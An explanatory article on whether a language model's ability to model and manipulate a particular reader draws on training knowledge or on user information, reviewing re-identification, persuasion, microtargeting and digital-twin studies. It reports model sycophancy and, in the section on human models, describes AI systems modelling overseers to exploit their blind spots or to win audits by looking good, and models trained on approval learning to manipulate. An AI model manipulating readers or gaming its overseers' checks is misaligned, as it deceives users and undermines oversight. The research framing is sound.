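# Training knowledge and user information as sources of a language model's ability to model and manipulate a particular reader

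## Two sources of what a model knows about its reader

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with extra training in answering questions and following instructions. Researchers worry that these systems could manipulate a particular reader by guessing that person's opinions and circumstances and choosing words to suit them.

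Any such ability needs information about the reader, which can come from two places. One is training, which leaves a model with a great deal of knowledge about people in general. The other is the conversation, together with whatever else the model receives about this one person while it runs. Someone who hears that a model can manipulate its readers should want to know which of the two is responsible, because the remedies differ: deleting a stored profile does nothing about what training left behind. ("Know" is shorthand. A model knows a fact, in this sense, if its output reliably changes with that fact.)

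### Weights and context

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers run a model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that fix its calculations, so that it predicts the next token better. The model picks up facts about people because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of surnames. A model learns from web text, books and news which groups carry which names, and can then guess ethnicity from a name without any labelled examples. The guess should get worse where the naming customs of two groups have converged, since the name then carries less information. *Aggregate knowledge* is what the weights hold about people in general and about groups.

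Post-training comes second and shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, often using a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible replies so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. One known side effect is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering a user when the model should correct or disagree with them. Post-training changes the weights too, but it ends before the user types anything.

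A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its *context* changes. The context is all the text the model has when it produces a reply, including hidden instructions from the company that runs the service. Every next-token probability depends on the whole context, so the same weights give different answers to a reader who has mentioned night shifts on a hospital ward and one who has mentioned a dairy herd. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the general phenomenon, in-context learning, as a model doing a task by conditioning on examples "without optimizing any parameters" (another word for weights).

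*Individual information* means facts about one user in the model's context, and *personalisation* means a change in the model's output in response to those facts. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tailored to you* that personalisation does not require the training data to include information about the user.

A model can get such facts from several sources. The user may state a fact in the current messages or reveal it unintentionally. *Memory* is a product feature that saves material from earlier conversations and puts it into later ones. A *supplied profile* is a description of the user that the user, an operator or a researcher places in the context; ChatGPT's "custom instructions" are an example. Some assistants can also use connected accounts, which provide data from other companies' apps.

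Giving a language model information about its user is technically simple. In a five-day trial with 992 participants, Akbulut and colleagues had a model turn one group's answers to an intake survey into a short prose portrait of each person. For another group, they summarised the previous days' chats. They personalised the model only by adding these portraits or summaries to the hidden instructions for the next session.

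A test meant to exclude personal information can include some by accident, because users do not see all of the context a model receives. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify who wrote anonymous texts and noticed that Claude Code, a command-line tool, had quoted the account holder's email address as evidence. They then moved nearly all their tests to a programming interface that carries no account details.

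### People whose own writing was in the training data

That study concerns an exception to the division between weights and context. If a person has published a lot, the weights can hold facts about them, and a model can recognise them without a profile or memory. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time from a single review, with no web search or list of candidates.

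The model identified some writers much more often than others. The researchers separately asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by users with none.

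The journalist Kelsey Piper had the same experience some months earlier. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 unpublished words with memory switched off, and that a friend got the same answer on his own computer. The model failed to identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names. Some of its wrong guesses were other members of the same circle, which looks more like knowledge of a group's shared style than of a person. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers repeated her test successfully with a passage from his 2019 book. This is a weaker test because the passage may have been in the training data.

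A model's weights can also store incidental details verbatim. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) prompted a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the text immediately before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in its training documents. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly.

Being able to name an author is much less than knowing what would sway them, but recognizing the author gives a model access to whatever else its weights hold about them. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked it to write comments in that person's style. The model later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the target for 74 of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify. Because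 a model was the judge, the test does not show that the imitations would fool a person. To use what it learned about someone in training, a model still needs something in the context that points to them, either a name or a passage of prose. For the many readers who have published almost nothing, any information about them as individuals has to come from the context.

### How the two sources combine

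Bayes' rule gives an idealised account of how the sources fit together. Let θ stand for the kind of person the reader is, and c for the context. Then

P(θ|c) ∝ P(c|θ) P(θ)

The term on the left, the *posterior*, is the probability that the reader is of kind θ given the context. P(θ), the *prior*, is how common that kind of person is among readers, before taking the context into account. P(c|θ), the *likelihood*, is how probable this context would be for a reader of that kind. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every θ and then scales the results to add up to 1.

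Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and a reader mentions in passing something that 30% of supporters and 10% of everyone else would mention. Among 1,000 readers, 120 of the 400 supporters and 60 of the 600 others would mention it. Supporters make up 120 of those 180 people, so the estimated probability that this reader supports the policy rises from 40% to 67%. Multiplying the initial odds of 40 to 60 by 3, the ratio of the two rates, gives the same result as odds of 2 to 1.

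Only the remark c came from the conversation. The 40% and the factor of three are aggregate knowledge, and if either were different, the same remark would lead to a different estimate. In a country where 10% of people support the policy, the remark raises the estimate only to 25%. If supporters and others mention the thing equally often, the estimate stays at 40%.

With more context, the model's estimate depends less on its prior, but the model still relies on training to interpret that context. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises the estimate to 86%, and if the reader declares support outright, the prior hardly matters. There is often no clear answer to how much of an inference came from personal data, because both sources were needed. The move from 40% to 67%, for example, required both the remark and the knowledge of what it signifies. An experimenter can still hold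 one source fixed and vary the other.

The idea that language models do something of this sort goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their θ is a hidden "concept" behind a document, for instance the habit of short biographies of going from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is looking at. Shown "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. In the theory, the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

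p(output|prompt) = ∫ p(output|concept, prompt) p(concept|prompt) d(concept)

Xie and colleagues studied artificial documents generated by a mixture of simple random processes. They proved that the model's best guess approaches the optimal one as the prompt includes more examples, provided the true concept is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small models on 1,000 synthetic documents built from five concepts, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Extra examples did not help when the training documents all shared a single concept, and prompts built on concepts absent from training also failed.

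Replacing "kind of document" with "kind of person" extends their argument, which did not deal with users. If the extension holds, a model can place a reader only among the kinds of people its training covered. Later work applies the rule to users. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026), a user has fixed, hidden preferences about flights. In each round, an assistant sees which of three flights the user likes best and should update its estimate of those preferences.

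Real models also contain something resembling a prior. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without changing the weights, the researchers extracted from each model a compact numerical summary of its guesses about the user in thousands of conversations. Most of that summary was the same for every user. When decoded, the shared part described a male, European, middle-income, apolitical user in a neutral mood and with harmless intentions, though the models were confident only about the intentions. This default user corresponds only loosely to P(θ). The researchers think the chats they used helped to shape it, so it is partly an average over one collection of conversations.

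### Where the idealisation fails

Xie and colleagues assumed that the model fits its training data exactly and that the true concept belongs to the family of concepts that generated the data. Their own small models departed from this ideal. Reordering the same four examples changed their accuracy by 10 to 40%, although order should carry no information when the examples are independent.

Models also update their beliefs by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are small and dated compared with today's leading systems. When shown the flips of a biased coin one at a time, the smaller models stayed too close to even odds, while the larger ones often moved towards certainty much faster than the evidence justified.

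A second task came nearer to modelling a reader. The models saw 50 film ratings by an unknown user, then had to identify which of four types the user belonged to and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian one, where 0 is a perfect match and 100 the worst possible. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. Some gap was unavoidable because the Bayesian answer drew on fuller information than the models had. Getting better at identifying the user's type did not reliably make a model better at predicting what the user would do, and a claim about manipulation depends on the second ability at least as much as the first.

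Models also update less reliably over long exchanges. In the strategic games of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models began by updating in a roughly Bayesian way, but the agreement between their internal estimates and the ideal updates fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of the simple games and by the third turn of the harder ones. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that putting earlier questions and answers into the context often leaves a model with estimates that contradict those answers. Post-training may also distort a model's estimates. Samanta and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its pretrained model gave well-calibrated probabilities and that post-training made their calibration considerably worse. Scale helps, at least before post-training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that, among pretrained models from five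 families, the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' theorem more closely.

None of these failures introduces another source of information. A model that overreacts to a clue is still combining the clue with what it learned in training. But the failures do mean that the formula can't be used to calculate how much a stored fact contributed to a given reply, so that has to be measured.

### Modelling, persuading and manipulating

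The word "manipulation" is often used for three different abilities. *Modelling* a reader means predicting their traits, opinions or behaviour. *Persuading* a reader means changing what they think or do, by any means. *Manipulating* a reader is narrower and means influencing them by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning.

A model that estimates the reader's chance of supporting the policy at 67% has modelled the reader but not yet influenced them. It could use that estimate to persuade or to manipulate. If it describes the policy's true costs and the reader has second thoughts, it has persuaded them. If it invents costs, or uses the reader's mention of a sick parent to frighten them into a quick decision, it has manipulated them.

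In another test, Samanta and colleagues had simulated users describe a quarrel, and some of the users blamed themselves. The models talked these users out of blame that the facts supported on 6 to 20% of turns, compared with 5% or less for users who took other tones. This is sycophancy, and it draws on individual information because the self-reproach was in the users' messages. Whether it is also manipulation depends on whether comforting someone with a false verdict bypasses their reasoning, and people will disagree about that.

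Most experiments measure modelling or persuasion, not manipulation. They score a model's guesses about a person or compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. Among the persuasion studies that Akbulut and colleagues review, one asked people how persuasive they found messages matched to their personality and how much they would pay or donate, and another tested how far conversations with a chatbot could shift views on political issues. A five-point shift looks the same in such data whether sound arguments or invented statistics produced it. To call the result manipulation, a researcher must also check whether the messages' claims are true and whether their appeals use pressure that bypasses the reader's judgement.

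## Stating the claim and listing its assumptions

The claim that a model can manipulate its readers is too vague to test. It could mean that a model has learned enough about people in general to mislead almost anyone, or that it exploits something one user mentioned last month. An experiment that settles whether the first is true may have no bearing on the second. The claim has at least four versions, which differ in what information the model needs and why it would use that information against anyone.

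In the *general-knowledge version*, aggregate knowledge is enough. Invented statistics, false deadlines and flattery work on many people, and a model can write them without knowing who will read them. Most research on persuasion by language models bears on this version, because most of it uses the same message for everyone. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages.

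In the *inference version*, the model infers a profile of the reader from ordinary messages and exploits it. For this to happen, the messages must contain clues, the model must interpret them correctly, the resulting guess must concern something that affects which arguments persuade the reader, and the reply must change because of that guess.

In the *profile version* of the claim, the model's ability to manipulate a particular reader comes from memory or a supplied profile. This version grew out of worries about political microtargeting, the use of personal data to choose a different message for each voter. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes microtargeting as tailoring messages to "personal vulnerabilities" and points out that AI tools and personality-inference models make it easier.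 Experimenters can test the profile version fairly directly by removing the profile or replacing it with a *mismatched profile*, one that belongs to somebody else.

In the *training version*, a model may learn to influence people with whatever information it has if developers reward it for replies that users approve of, or if an operator trains it on what gets people to act. That information can be entirely general. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a project that searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author that were close in time and similar in meaning but had received very different numbers of likes. A "teacher" model learned to explain why one tweet in each pair got more likes, and the researchers used its explanations to train a small model. The method needs no profile of any reader because it compares messages.

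Only the training version explains why a model would manipulate anyone. The others need a motive from another source. An operator can supply one, for instance when a campaign or a seller puts an instruction to persuade into the hidden part of the context. Training can also leave the model with a tendency to produce replies that sway people, which counts here as the model's own motive even if the model has no desires.

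| | General knowledge | Inference | Profile | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Weaknesses that most people share | This reader's traits, guessed from their messages | This reader's traits, taken from memory or a profile | Anything in the weights or the context |
| **Use** | Deceptive or pressuring messages that suit almost anyone | Replies that exploit the guess | Replies that exploit the recorded facts | Whatever kind of influence earned reward |
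| **Differences between people** | None needed | Different readers respond best to different messages | Different readers respond best to different messages | None needed, though they add opportunities |
| **Motive** | An operator's instruction, or a tendency left by training | An operator's instruction, or a tendency left by training | An operator's instruction, or a tendency left by training | The training reward |
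| **Access** | The reader's attention | Enough of the reader's own words to contain clues | Accurate data about the right person | During training, a signal that tracks influence, such as approval or clicks |
| **Observation that would refute it** | Manipulative messages written without individual information move readers no more than neutral text does | The model's guesses are no better than base rates, or hiding the reader's earlier messages from the model makes its replies no less effective | The right profile moves readers no more than a mismatched profile or none | A copy of the model trained on such rewards manipulates no more than a copy trained without them, given the same information |

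All four versions can be true at once, and evidence against one usually doesn't refute the others. It can even support another. Suppose that, over a long conversation, a model persuades people equally well with and without their profiles. Individual information may have been useless, or the model may have inferred the same facts from what people typed. In the second case, the profile version fails because the inference version is true. A refutation also applies only to the models, topics and readers tested, so a null result for tax policy is weak evidence about a companion app's influence on a lonely user.

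### The case for AI systems without models of people

A more radical response to the concern is to build AI systems that know little about people. Kumar and Garrabrant called for more work on this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use *human model* to mean a model of human preferences, thought or behaviour that a system learns from what people say, do and approve of. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, but the reasoning applies to language models too.

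The first argument is about checking an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and its makers inspect the design before building anything. They can judge only whether it looks good. If the system has extensive knowledge of transport but none of its makers, a design that looks good to them is probably good, because the system could not have tailored it to their judgment. If the system can also model what people approve of, it may produce a design that wins their approval but serves passengers less well.

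Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of *mutual information*, a measure of how much observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which raises the score but makes it a worse measure of what the student knows.

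Keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem entirely. If developers reject every design that looks wrong and keep debugging until one passes, they are also selecting for designs that look right, whether or not they are. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout the system's search for a design.

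The second argument is about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people could infer what mistakes its overseers might make, which loopholes they might miss and how they would react to its behaviour. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They worry that a bug could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them, and would prefer any faulty system to lack the knowledge needed for the worst outcomes.

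They also argue that a system without human models is hard to use well, because people's wishes are the main source of information about what behaviour is useful. Human models are also hard to avoid, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. They suggest reducing the risk by, for example, training in computer-generated virtual worlds, which seems much less likely to produce human models than training on text and video made by people.

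The argument about manipulation supports the general-knowledge version. The argument about audits lends some support to the training version, because a system rewarded for approval can earn that reward by looking good without being good. Neither argument depends on facts about one particular reader. Today's chat assistants learned from human writing, so they already satisfy the premise about knowledge. For them, the nearest practical equivalent of the proposal is filtering information about people out of the training text. Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons to expect manipulation from such systems but don't measure how often it happens, and an accurate model of people makes manipulation possible without making it likely.

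Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, agreed that understanding people makes manipulation easier but thought the proposal gave up too much. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a long conversation in which the two tried to locate their disagreement. Human oversight is central to Shah's case. People who train a system by judging its reasoning as well as its results may catch one that reaches acceptable answers by dangerous means. But feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about the people who give it, so a developer determined to keep human models out would have to forgo much of that oversight. Shah expected the oversight to do more for safety than excluding human models would.

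During the conversation, Shah came to accept that feedback on reasoning would teach a physics system more about people than he had first appreciated. He used invented numbers to illustrate this: such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, but add only 1% in a system for sales or marketing, where the task already requires understanding customers. He thought the task mattered more than the source of the feedback, and he favoured steering AI towards science and engineering and away from sales. He also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. If a system far more capable than people had any use for more resources, it would have reason to learn about the humans around it and could do so quickly.

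Garrabrant had meanwhile changed the basis of his argument. He now worried most that an overseer might be unable to tell some kinds of thinking apart. He thought that with enough work, people might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw little hope of distinguishing a system that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about this.

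Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether overseers can recognise manipulation. If they can, their feedback is probably useful enough to justify the knowledge of people it gives a model, but otherwise it may train the model to manipulate them. Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought an approach without human models was likely to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted more people to explore it because he was dissatisfied with every alternative, while Shah would not have put resources into it.

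### Why tailoring helps only as far as people differ

Unlike the general-knowledge version, the inference and profile versions assume that different people respond best to different messages. If everyone responded best to the same message, a persuader would have no reason to care who is reading.

Suppose argument A moves half of all readers 6 points towards a policy and the rest 2 points, and argument B does the reverse. A persuader who sends everyone the same argument moves them 4 points on average, whichever argument it is. One who knows every reader's type, and sends each the argument that suits them, gets 6. If the persuader identifies the type correctly 60% of the time, the average is

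0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4

With these two arguments, no profile can yield more than 6, however detailed. Being right 60% of the time captures a fifth of the possible gain, because a coin toss is right 50% of the time and gains nothing.

More generally, let e(i, m) be the effect of message m on reader i. The most that tailoring can add is

gain = averageᵢ [ maxₘ e(i, m) ] − maxₘ [ averageᵢ e(i, m) ]

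The first term is the average effect when each reader gets the message that is best for them. The second is the highest average effect that any single message has across all readers. The gain is zero whenever the same message is best for everybody.

The gain from tailoring a message to each reader can be zero even if people differ enormously in how persuadable they are. If half the readers move 10 points whatever they read and the other half never move, a persuader gains nothing by varying the message. Knowing which readers are persuadable would still help a persuader with a limited budget decide whom to contact, but that use of personal data is different from finding the words that work on a particular reader.

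The gain from tailoring also shrinks as the best general message improves. If argument A were one point stronger for everyone and argument B one point weaker, sending A to everyone would yield 5, while perfect tailoring would still yield 6. Tailoring that is right 60% of the time would still yield 4.4, so a sensible persuader would ignore the guess and send A to everyone. Tailoring would have to be right 75% of the time to break even. Information about a reader helps in choosing a message only if it is reliable enough to change the choice.

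People find it hard to choose the best general message. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that young, highly political campaign staff assume that what works on them also works on less political voters, and so probably pass over more effective advertisements. A model with better aggregate knowledge could improve on their choice without learning anything about individual voters. This would strengthen the general-knowledge version of the claim and reduce what tailoring could add.

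### How much tailoring adds in political advertising

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), described in MIT News, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured how much microtargeting adds to the persuasiveness of political messages. Public concern had been high since the 2016 US election, when it emerged that the firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters, but it was unclear whether such targeting worked. The researchers ran their experiments on an online survey platform in 2022.

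In the first phase, more than 23,000 people took part in mock campaigns on two issues, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and a universal basic income. A control group received basic information about the policy. Each of the other groups watched one of many video advertisements, so the researchers could see which worked best overall and which worked best on particular kinds of people. They trained a machine-learning model on the results.

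The second phase compared strategies on more than 5,000 people. Some saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one picked at random, and some saw the one the model selected for them based on one to four personal characteristics. A control group again received only the basic information.

Targeting advertisements by one characteristic, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Targeting by several characteristics at once, such as ideology, age and moral values, added no further benefit.

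The 70% gain is relative to the effect of the best single advertisement. If that advertisement moves opinion by one point, targeting adds 0.7 of a point. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting often helps but is "clearly not mind control". The relative gain is still large. In the example with arguments A and B, perfect tailoring gains only 50%, and for a gain of 70% the better-suited argument would have to work nearly six times as well as the other. At least some of the advertisements must therefore have affected different groups very differently.

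It is less clear why further characteristics failed to help. They may have added little to what one characteristic already predicted, or the narrower groups may have differed but contained too few people for the model to learn which advertisement suited each group. More data would make a richer profile useful only if the second explanation is right.

A participant's party affiliation, like any clue about a reader, was useful only because the first phase had shown how thousands of other people with that affiliation responded. The profile version therefore also requires knowing which messages work on which kinds of people, and a model could have many facts about a user without knowing this.

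The benefit of targeting differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. Rand added that political campaigns seldom get good feedback. A company that advertises a product online can see who buys it and adjust its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns whose vote it changed. A chat assistant's feedback falls between the two, since it receives the reader's replies but usually no information about what the reader later does.

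Targeting on more traits has helped in at least one other setting. *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities* estimated how well targeted messages could steer people towards efficient light bulbs, measured by the average energy intensity of their choices, where lower is better. Targeting on the ten most influential traits lowered the average from 1.87, under the best uniform message, to 1.86, and targeting on twenty lowered it from 1.88 to 1.84. Even a drop of 0.01 can correspond to a fall of more than 0.5% in energy consumption. The finding that one trait is enough may therefore be specific to political issues, on which party affiliation already divides people sharply.

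Research on election advertising has often found small effects that vary little from person to person. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, showed people in an online survey one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden and trained a model to predict which would work best on whom. If people do respond uniformly, choosing advertisements this way gains little. But averages can hide opposite responses that cancel out. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied a large digital campaign to defeat Donald Trump in a presidential election and found no average effect on turnout. Turnout rose slightly among people who leaned towards Biden and fell slightly among people who leaned towards Trump, and both changes helped the campaign.

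The advertising experiments used fixed sets of messages, whereas a language model can write a new one for each reader. If a user has mentioned a parent's illness, the model can write an appeal around it that no general campaign would contain. The maximum effect of tailoring could therefore be much larger than when choosing from a handful of videos. It is unsettled whether this happens in practice, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises mixed results for AI-written messages.

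A persuader can also use a profile to decide what to leave out. In a discussion of climate policy, the LSE Impact Blog (2025) contrasts broad appeals, which can shift public attitudes without individual data, with campaigns that hide or emphasise different parts of a message for different people. A model that tailored its messages this way could mislead every reader about a policy without writing a false sentence, and fact-checking its claims would not reveal this.

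## Measuring how well a model predicts one person, with and without personal information

A model must be able to tell readers apart to tailor text to them. Researchers can test this ability separately from persuasion by asking the model to predict how particular people will answer a set of questions, and varying how much information it gets about each person.

Researchers recruit a group of people, collect a long record about each one, and then ask them questions that the record doesn't contain. A model predicts each person's answers first with no information about the person, then with a few demographic facts such as age and party, and then with the full record. The model's weights stay the same, so any improvement comes from individual information in the context. The score with no information measures the model's aggregate knowledge.

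The researchers asked the same people the same questions again some weeks later. People often change their answers, and a model shouldn't be expected to predict an answer that the person would not repeat. Three easy comparisons are also useful: random answers, the same answer for everyone, and predictions made from another person's profile. Much of the disagreement about how well models predict individuals comes from studies that left out the same-answer comparison.

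### The Columbia digital-twin study

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on an unusually large scale. They use *digital twin* to mean a language model that is given a record of one person and told to answer as that person would. Most of the team worked at Columbia University. Science Advances published the paper in 2026 under the same title, and Scimex published the news release as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

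The records came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Database Report*. Its 2,058 American participants had answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, taking almost two and a half hours on average. Each record was about 128,000 characters of text. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms, willingness to share misinformation and views on online privacy. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, then answered the same questions on each person's behalf.

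The researchers scored the predictions in two ways. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average gap between prediction and answer, as a fraction of the answer scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the gap is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. *Correlation*, calculated separately for each outcome, measures whether people with higher predicted answers also give higher answers.

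| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

With the person's full record, the model scored 0.748, only 0.119 more than random answers, which score 0.629. The model achieved 0.105 of that gain, or 88%, with no information about the person. Demographics added 0.012, and the hundreds of further answers in the record added 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

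Individual information improved correlation more, raising it from 0.080 to 0.197. This is still weak, since the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The correlation was above zero even when the model had no information about anyone because some participants saw different versions of a question or took part in different experimental conditions, and the model responded to those differences.

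Changing the set-up helped only slightly. Turning off the randomness in GPT-4.1's choice of words raised the correlation to 0.232, the best result of any configuration. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. All of these models are at least a year old. The twins did relatively well on cognitive tasks, personality and people's dealings with technology. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, and they tended to give the respectable answer. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, so an average over all readers hides some variation between them.

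### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose three people answer a question with 60, 70 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model predicts 70 for all of them. Its errors are 10, 0 and 10, which average 6.7, so it scores 93.3 out of 100. But its predictions are the same for all three people, so they wouldn't help a persuader tailor a different message to each one. Another model might predict 40, 50 and 60, which puts the people in the right order with the right distances between them, but it scores only 80 because every prediction is 20 points too low.

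One of Peng and colleagues' studies asked people how far they felt a lack of control. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The record made the model far better at telling people apart on this question. Accuracy can therefore be high when a model can't distinguish between individuals, and can barely rise when individual information helps it do so.

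In the original evaluation of Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues had a model predict participants' answers that were withheld from it. They reported an average accuracy of about 72%, which was 88% of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own earlier answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reconstructed the evaluation and added a predictor that gives everybody the average answer. This predictor reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the model, so the model's high score alone doesn't show that it could predict how one participant differs from another.

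Few researchers have made that comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that proposed language models as stand-ins for human respondents. Only six checked predictions against each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of the six compared the model with the average answer.

### Separating the person from the question

Ahn and colleagues took the released predictions from Peng and colleagues' study, and predictions for three other public datasets, and removed the part that a constant answer could supply. They begin by splitting each answer in two:

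answer = item mean + deviation

The *item mean* is the average human answer to one question, and the *deviation* is one person's answer minus that average. In the example above, the item mean is 70 and the deviations are −10, 0 and +10. The researchers also subtract the item mean from the model's predictions, so a constant prediction of 70 becomes 0 for everyone and earns no credit.

*De-meaned R²* is the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations across all person-question pairs. It runs from 0% to 100%. Ahn and colleagues calculated it for the 133 questions in the Columbia study that had ordered, bounded answer scales, using GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off. De-meaned R² was 0.10% with no information about the person and 2.19% with 14 demographic facts, about half of the 4.44% reached with the full record.

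The effect was small but real. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant, which amounts to giving the model a mismatched profile, and repeated this 10,000 times. De-meaned R² never rose above 0.036%. The model therefore gained something from the right person's details that it could not get from another person's.

Even so, the average answer of the other participants beat the model's predictions in all four datasets, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The contest is uneven, because the average draws on other people's answers to the very question and the model has never seen them. But it is still strange that a model with real information about each person should lose to a constant. Some algebra shows how this can happen. For a given question, let *r* be the correlation between predictions and answers across people, and let *s* be the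 spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers. If the model gets the average right, its mean squared error as a multiple of the constant's error is

1 + s² − 2rs

In the Columbia study, *r* was about 0.23 at this setting and *s* was typically 0.63, which gives roughly 1.11, or 11% more error than the constant. Error is lowest when *s* equals *r*, so a model with this little information about people should let its predictions vary only about a quarter as much as real answers do. It would then have around 5% less error than the constant. GPT-4.1 also missed the item means by 8.6 points on average, which added to its error.

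Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and that a twin with the full record was closer to a twin with no information than to the person it was imitating. They call this insufficient individuation, and it is a fault if the aim is to imitate a population. For predicting individuals, though, the formula suggests that the answers varied too much, because the model moved them further from the average than its evidence about each person justified.

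### How much of a person there is to predict

A score of 4.44% would be less disappointing if most deviations were random, since no model could predict those. To find out, Ahn and colleagues turned to Twin-2K-500, whose participants had answered 49 suitable questions twice, about four weeks apart. They split the deviation again:

deviation = stable signal + noise

The *stable signal* is the part that both of a person's answers share, and *noise* is the part that changes. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated and equally large, then the correlation between the two sets of deviations is equal to the stable share of the variance:

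retest correlation = Var(stable signal) / [Var(stable signal) + Var(noise)]

This came to 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. No predictor could have a de-meaned R² above 61.2% on these questions. A person's own earlier answer would score only about 37% (0.612 squared), because that answer is noisy too. GPT-4.1-mini, with the full record, scored 5.28%, so most of the variance it missed was stable.

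Participants in the Columbia study answered each question only once, so applying the 61.2% figure to them assumes that their answers were just as stable. If only 30% of the variance had been stable, the model's 4.44% would still be only a seventh of the predictable variance, instead of a fourteenth.

The stable signal has two parts. Some people give higher answers than others to almost every question, and this general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points were question-specific, as when someone is keener than most people on higher fuel taxes but less keen than most on a sugar tax. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part. A persuader mostly needs the question-specific part, because the general tendency does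 not show which argument would suit a particular reader.

### Whether the record or the model is to blame

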